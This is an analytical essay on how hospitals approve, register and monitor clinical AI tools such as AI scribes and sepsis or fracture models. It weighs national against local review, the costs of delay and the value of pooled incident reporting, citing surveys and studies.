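A hospital does better to specify the evidence it wants and leave the product's legal class to the law. The supplier would have to state in writing whether its product is a medical device under current MHRA guidance and, if so, in which class, and attach the certificate if the law requires one. Either way, it would also have to provide its DCB0129 safety case and figures on how often the product's summaries omit or invent something important. A clause with these requirements would still work whatever MHRA decides after its 2027 consultation on classification.

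The loss of Class 1 status probably matters less for accuracy than some critics fear. According to HTN, the National Commission found that self-declaration leaves a limited understanding of many products' risks and benefits. But device status also brings other duties, including monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents to MHRA. A hospital can replace part of this by requiring the scribe's supplier to report serious errors to all its customers. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the objection that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. That is a strong reason for the hospital to have specialists check a sample of summaries before doctors depend on them. There is still little evidence on harm, and HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* says England's health safety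 investigator has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals.

A scribe's legal status can also change after approval. MHRA tells manufacturers to consider the device rules whenever they change a product, and does not accept a general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if the company makes medical claims elsewhere. The hospital's reviewer should therefore read the supplier's website and sales slides as well as its manual. In their joint letter, NHS England and MHRA ask boards to have a process to review new functions that may alter a product's status. They also want contracts to give hospitals the right to monitor performance and manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model.

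### One national list or many local registers

A national body could question each supplier once on behalf of all hospitals, instead of every hospital asking the same questions. It could afford specialists in security, statistics and device law, whom an 80-bed hospital will never employ. It would have caught the contradiction in Somerset's policy, or at least there would be only one policy to correct. Suppliers would face one set of requirements, and patients' protection would depend less on which hospital treated them.

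Pooling reports would also reveal rare errors. Suppose a scribe leaves out a serious drug allergy once in 20,000 consultations. A hospital with 40,000 consultations a year would average two such errors and might notice neither. A hundred hospitals of that size would average 200 a year, and if even a tenth of those errors were reported to a national team, the team would have 20 cases to compare.

The best argument for local registers is that a national team doesn't know the conditions in each hospital. It doesn't know that Northfield's minor injuries unit has a different make of X-ray machine, or that the radiologist's report takes a week in August. A local manager can also suspend a system within an hour. A mistake on a national list affects every hospital at once, while separate testing gives hospitals many chances to notice it. If Epic's sepsis model had been on a national list, Michigan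 Medicine might never have tested it.

Most of the disagreement disappears if the national body and the hospitals answer different questions. As an invented example, suppose 100 hospitals each spend 120 hours reviewing the same high-risk product, a total of 12,000 hours. A national team could instead spend 600 hours on what is the same everywhere: device status, security, the supplier's safety case and the published evidence. If each hospital then spent 40 hours on its own patients, equipment and workflow, the total would be 4,600 hours. The time saved is large under most plausible figures, and each hospital would still test the product locally.

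NHS England's scribe registry isn't yet enough for the national part of this work, because it relies on suppliers to certify their own products and covers only one kind of product. A list that hospitals could rely on would identify the exact version, show who had checked the evidence, and include the results of local tests, including failures. The National Commission's planned collection of hospital practice could be a first step towards such a list if it includes test results as well as policies.

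Some hospitals couldn't manage even the 40 hours. They could use results from a hospital with the same equipment and similar patients, or share a reviewer with neighbouring hospitals. If neither is possible, a small hospital can reasonably use the listed low-risk tools and hold off on the high-risk ones. Waiting is frustrating for a hospital with no radiologist at night, where such a tool might help most, but that hospital is also the least likely to notice when the tool is wrong.

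## Does hospital approval make patients safer?

Hospital approval protects patients only if hospitals can tell good systems from bad ones, clinicians use only systems on the register, someone keeps checking those systems after launch, and refusing bad systems prevents more harm than delaying good ones causes. There is some evidence on each of these conditions, but most of it concerns what hospitals do rather than what happens to their patients.

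A direct test would compare patients' outcomes in hospitals that require approval and hospitals that don't. A simple comparison would mislead, because hospitals that test their AI tend to be richer and to belong to larger systems, so their patients might do better anyway. Counting reported AI errors could make approval look harmful, since hospitals will find more errors once they start looking. A fairer study would introduce the approval requirement at, say, 30 hospitals in random order and have outside reviewers check the same kind of cases at all of them.

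*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care, only six of which came from primary studies. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less on a seven-point scale for implementability, which includes feasibility and the resources needed. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a process at Duke University Health System that takes models through a series of checkpoints. The process covered 52 models when its developers published it. This shows that a large health system can put many models through checkpoints, but not that its patients came to less harm as a result.

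### Telling good systems from bad ones

Michigan Medicine's test of Epic's sepsis model showed that a hospital can expose a weak system by testing it. Many hospitals don't test their systems, or test only some of them. Among US hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, 61% tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a study that Nong and colleagues published in Health Affairs in January 2025 (covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). The sample was 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. Testing was more common at hospitals with higher operating margins and at members of larger systems, according to Healthcare Dive. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists cost, a lack of technical capacity and the lack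 of any incentive as reasons for skipping the tests.

ASTP, the US government's office for health technology policy, compared the 2023 and 2024 answers. The percentages are shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Check on the hospital's own models | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
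| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they tested nothing. For accuracy, 82% had tested some models and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3%. But the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the hospital is very unlikely to have an approval process that depends on the results.

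*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports, from the 2024 answers, that 47% of hospitals using predictive models did all three checks on most or all of their models. At another 33%, no single check covered most of the models.

These figures are probably too high. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and those with a process to describe may have been more likely to respond. ASTP also doesn't report what the tests involved or how many tools failed. A hospital that looked at 50 old cases and one that ran a three-month silent trial could both truthfully answer yes.

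Hospitals have a quickly growing amount of AI to check. In the newest wave of the survey, from 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI. The share using generative AI built into the health record rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. This growth makes the testing rates less reassuring, because they are for predictive models, whose scores a hospital can compare with what later happened to the patient. Everson and colleagues note that the science of checking generative tools is still emerging.

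Even a hospital that tests carefully can approve a bad system. Hussein and colleagues describe a widely used public set of medical images in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube to treat it. A model trained on these images may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. If a hospital tested the model on its own archive, where many such patients would also have tubes, the model would do well. But it could miss a patient who has just arrived with an untreated collapsed lung, when an alert would be most useful. To catch this, the hospital has to test the model separately on untreated patients.

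Hussein and colleagues also mention an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their health needs, and so wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than white patients. A hospital that checked the algorithm's predictions against actual costs might have found them quite accurate. The fault was in predicting cost instead of health needs, so only a reviewer who questioned that choice would have found it.

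Hospitals can't make up for weak local tests by reading clinical trials, because few products have any. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde searched one trial registry and one database of papers, so the count will have missed some studies, especially of products that the manufacturer later renamed. But even if ten times as many devices had a study of patient outcomes, they would be about 2% of the total.

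A hospital that tests locally can probably catch a system that is plainly inaccurate on its own patients, but finding out whether an accurate system helps those patients is much harder.

### Whether clinicians keep to the register

In May 2023, South Metropolitan Health Service, which runs public hospitals in Perth, found that a doctor had used an AI chatbot to write a patient's discharge summary. The chief executive, Paul Forden, emailed all staff on 8 May, telling them to immediately stop using tools such as ChatGPT for any work involving patient or other potentially sensitive information. He wrote that new technology required "a considered decision and approval at an organisation level". The Medical Republic's *Ban on bot use when patient data involved* reports that the doctor had not entered any information that identified the patient, and that the health service was trialling its own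 AI dictation software at the time.

The episode is an early example of an approval requirement introduced in response to unapproved use. It gives little idea of how common such use was, since the health service found one doctor but may have missed others. The email was about confidentiality and security, not whether the discharge summary was correct.

A hospital can't rely on its network records to measure how often staff break the rule, because the records miss what doctors do on their own phones. An anonymous survey would probably be more accurate, as long as staff believed it was anonymous.

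The amount of unapproved use matters a lot for safety. Suppose clinicians at a hospital write 1,000 notes a week with AI, 700 with the approved scribe and 300 with chatbots on their phones. If 2% of the scribe's notes and 4% of the chatbots' contain serious errors, that makes 14 from the scribe and 12 from the chatbots, or 26 in total. The hospital then tests the scribe properly and gets its error rate down to 1%, which reduces the total to 19. But if the stricter process makes the scribe so awkward to use that clinicians switch to chatbots for another 200 notes, the total rises to 25, almost as many as before.

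A ban therefore works best when, as in Somerset's policy, staff have an approved tool for the same job.

### What happens after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026), a short article, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. The review found that none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing.

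The figure does not support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". A hospital can have an oversight mechanism that a study doesn't report, particularly if the researchers wrote the study soon after launch. The article doesn't name the review or explain how the 12 studies were chosen or what counted as formal oversight. At most, the figure shows that researchers seldom describe oversight after launch, which makes it hard for other hospitals to copy.

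The result also seems to conflict with ASTP's survey, in which 79% of hospitals said they monitored at least some models after launch. Both could be right, because an IT department that checks a model's accuracy every month is monitoring it even if no clinician sees the results. Evans (2026) found a similar gap in published frameworks for decision-support tools, none of which suggested involving health professionals in surveillance once a product was on the market. Leaving them out matters because a nurse may notice within a week that an alert always arrives too late, which a monthly accuracy figure would not show.

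Even a hospital that wants to monitor its AI will find little research on how to do it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) described the evidence on specific methods as sparse. Two years later, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, still listed basic unanswered questions, including which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a model when the correct answers arrive late or for only a few patients.

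Hospitals often have to wait to learn whether a model's predictions were right. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, the hospital has to wait a month to check each prediction. Treatment can also make a correct alert look wrong. If a model warns of sepsis and the doctor gives antibiotics in time, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the hospital's records will show a false alarm. A useful model would then look worse in monitoring the more doctors acted on its alerts.

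In ASTP's survey, 74% of hospitals said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Only 55% named a designated senior executive. Having several reviewers is sensible before approval, because each can find different faults, but after launch everyone may assume that someone else is monitoring the system. Swansea Bay had a similar problem, where each committee handled part of the work and nobody led it.

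Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports similar advice from Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, an American nonprofit that collects reports of medical device problems. Schabacker says that before hospitals introduce a tool, they should decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take it offline.

### How much delay is worth it

Critics of approval processes point out that delay also leads to deaths, because patients go without a tool that works until the paperwork is finished. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that for rural and independent hospitals the technology gap "can become a care gap". ASTP found that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent ones.

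Some evidence suggests that careful hospitals adopt AI more slowly. In Everson and colleagues' data, 61% of the hospitals that consistently did only one of the three checks were already using generative AI in their health records. Of those that did all three, 40% were using it and another 40% planned to within a year. If they kept to those plans, the careful hospitals would have caught up after about a year. But the study can't show that the checks caused the difference, and large chains that decide for many hospitals at once may explain part of it.

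Hospitals rarely have the numbers needed to judge whether a delay is worthwhile, but an invented example shows which numbers matter. Suppose a hospital is offered ten AI tools in a year. Eight are good, and each prevents four serious harms a year. Two are bad, and each causes 12 serious harms before staff notice and remove it after a year. The hospital's review catches one bad tool, so it prevents 12 harms. During the review, patients go without the eight good tools, which together would prevent 32 harms a year, or about 2.7 a month.

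Longest worthwhile delay = harms prevented by refusals ÷ harms that the good tools prevent per month = 12 ÷ 2.7 = 4.5 months

A three-month review would cause 8 harms through delay and prevent 12, so patients would be better off. A six-month review would cause 16, more than it would prevent, so patients would be worse off. The break-even review length changes a lot if one of the assumptions changes.

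| Assumption that changes | Longest worthwhile delay |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 months |
| The review catches both bad tools | 9 months |
| Each good tool prevents one harm a year instead of four | 18 months |
| Staff notice a bad tool after three months instead of a year | About 5 weeks |
| Only one tool in 20 is bad | About 4 weeks |

Good monitoring can replace part of the review. If a hospital would notice a fault within weeks, it can approve the tool quickly and watch it closely, although some patients will be harmed before anyone acts. For example, a doctor may notice that an AI scribe has invented a symptom. A long review makes more sense where a fault would stay hidden, as when image-reconstruction software removes a tumour from a scan and the radiologist can't see it.

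Wrongly refusing a good tool can also harm patients. Suppose the three-month review in the example catches one bad tool but also turns away one of the eight good ones. Over the first year, patients still suffer one fewer harm than they would have without the review. In the second year they suffer four more, because the good tool is still missing and staff would by then have removed the bad one anyway. Refusals should therefore have a review date, as approvals do. Hospitals are less likely to think of this because patients don't complain about tools the hospital never bought.

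Figures for the share of bad tools are hard to find, but recalls give a rough guide. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, about 6%, had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, mostly because of diagnostic errors. The share of tools that would do badly at a particular hospital is probably higher, since a recall needs a fault in the product itself and somebody to report it.

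The timing of the recalls gives a cautious hospital a reason to let others use a new product first. But manufacturers and regulators find many faults only because somebody is using the device, so if every hospital waited a year, the recalls would come a year later.

A fast route for low-risk tools is the usual reply to the objection about delay. It helps mainly by saving work, which frees reviewers to deal with the important requests sooner. It may not save many lives directly, because the tools that could prevent the most harm are often the ones that could do the most damage. For a high-risk tool that looks promising, a limited approval is more useful, because some patients benefit while the hospital collects the evidence it needs to decide whether to use the tool for the rest.

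### Small hospitals, repeated work and misplaced trust

Hussein and colleagues found that most published frameworks suit large academic centres with their own data scientists and statisticians. They propose instead a model with five levels, from "Initial/Ad Hoc" to "Leading". A hospital finds its current level in each of seven areas and aims for a realistic next step. A small hospital might decide that it needs a named person in charge and a way to report errors, and leave developing AI models to others.

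This is more realistic than telling a 25-bed hospital to copy Duke, but the tools are no safer in a small hospital. A hospital with a low level of governance should permit correspondingly few uses. Template policies such as the Kansas Health Institute's help with drafting, which is the easy part, but the hospital still needs someone who knows that 50 test cases are too few.

Sharing the assessment would help hospitals that lack expertise and reduce repeated work. In early 2024, American officials were discussing "assurance labs" that would test AI products for many hospitals. Word & Brown's *Artificial intelligence is making critical health care decisions. The sheriff is MIA* (2024) reports the main worry, that a product tested on a major university campus might not work as well in a small rural hospital. Mark Sendak of Duke told senators that every health care organisation needs to be able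 to govern AI locally. But if a lab published its results by type of patient and equipment, a rural hospital could at least look for a tested site that resembled its own. Schabacker also advises buyers to look for similar hospitals that already have the device and, if possible, get an outside opinion on it.

Approval may make clinicians less watchful. A nurse who sees a tool on the hospital's register may reasonably assume that somebody competent has checked it, and look less carefully at its output. If so, a weak approval process could be worse than none, because clinicians would trust the tool more without it being much safer.

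The usual statistics make it difficult to tell whether this is happening. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a systematic review of 50 studies, found four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A low rate could mean that the alerts were good or that nobody was thinking about them. Schabacker makes the same point about X-rays. A hospital can require a clinician to look at the image and still not know how often the clinician catches a serious mistake.

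Northfield can measure whether its clinicians get worse at finding fractures unaided. They read each X-ray before they see FractureLamp's marks, so if the software records that first reading, the hospital can compare it with the radiologist's report. Suppose the clinicians find 90% of fractures unaided in the first month and 82% a year later. They may have come to rely on the marks, but new staff or harder cases could also explain the drop, so the hospital would need to investigate before blaming the software. If reliance is the cause, Northfield could respond with training or by switching the software off for some shifts.

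A register entry can also reduce misplaced trust by listing the tool's weaknesses, not just the reassuring word "approved". For example, a nurse who reads that the tool misses more fractures in patients over 75 has something specific to check.

### Collecting failures from many hospitals

Most of these questions would be easier to answer if hospitals pooled reports of AI failures. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, August 2026) reported that health care providers could now send AI-related problems to ECRI's existing reporting network. The network had begun to receive reports by November, according to Health Data Management.

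ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating how AI devices perform over time where clinicians use them, and is looking for American hospitals to help build it. Schabacker announced the contract at a conference on 18 November but did not give its value, a timetable or the names of any participating hospitals, so it is too early to judge the project.

The two efforts should produce different kinds of evidence. Incident reports are good at revealing unexpected faults, but staff can only report what they notice, and a doctor may not realise that AI contributed to a mistake. A missed fracture looks the same in the records whether or not the software was running. Measuring a device's performance in the same way at several hospitals takes more work, but it can reveal a decline that no single member of staff would notice.

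Incident reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how many hospitals use the product. A fault reported by 12 hospitals is alarming if 15 use the product and much less so if 1,500 do. Usually nobody outside the company knows that number.

In *Bridging the gap*, published in The Lancet Digital Health, Corso, Kim and colleagues argue that American rules on decision-support software are ambiguous and that regulators enforce them lightly. Health systems know that some of the software they use falls within the FDA's remit, but have little reason to change what they do. Corso and colleagues propose public disclosure of decision-support software, structured talks between industry and the FDA, and updates to the FDA's guidance.

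A public registry would be the natural way to disclose the software. To help improve safety, it would have to list which version each hospital uses and when the hospital started and stopped using it. Researchers could then compare the number of incident reports with the number of hospitals using the software, and compare hospitals that tested a product before adopting it with those that didn't. Suppliers may object to revealing their customers, and hospitals may worry about helping hackers, as East Sussex did when it refused to release its list. Publishing the versions a few months late, or giving them only to researchers, would address most of the security concern.
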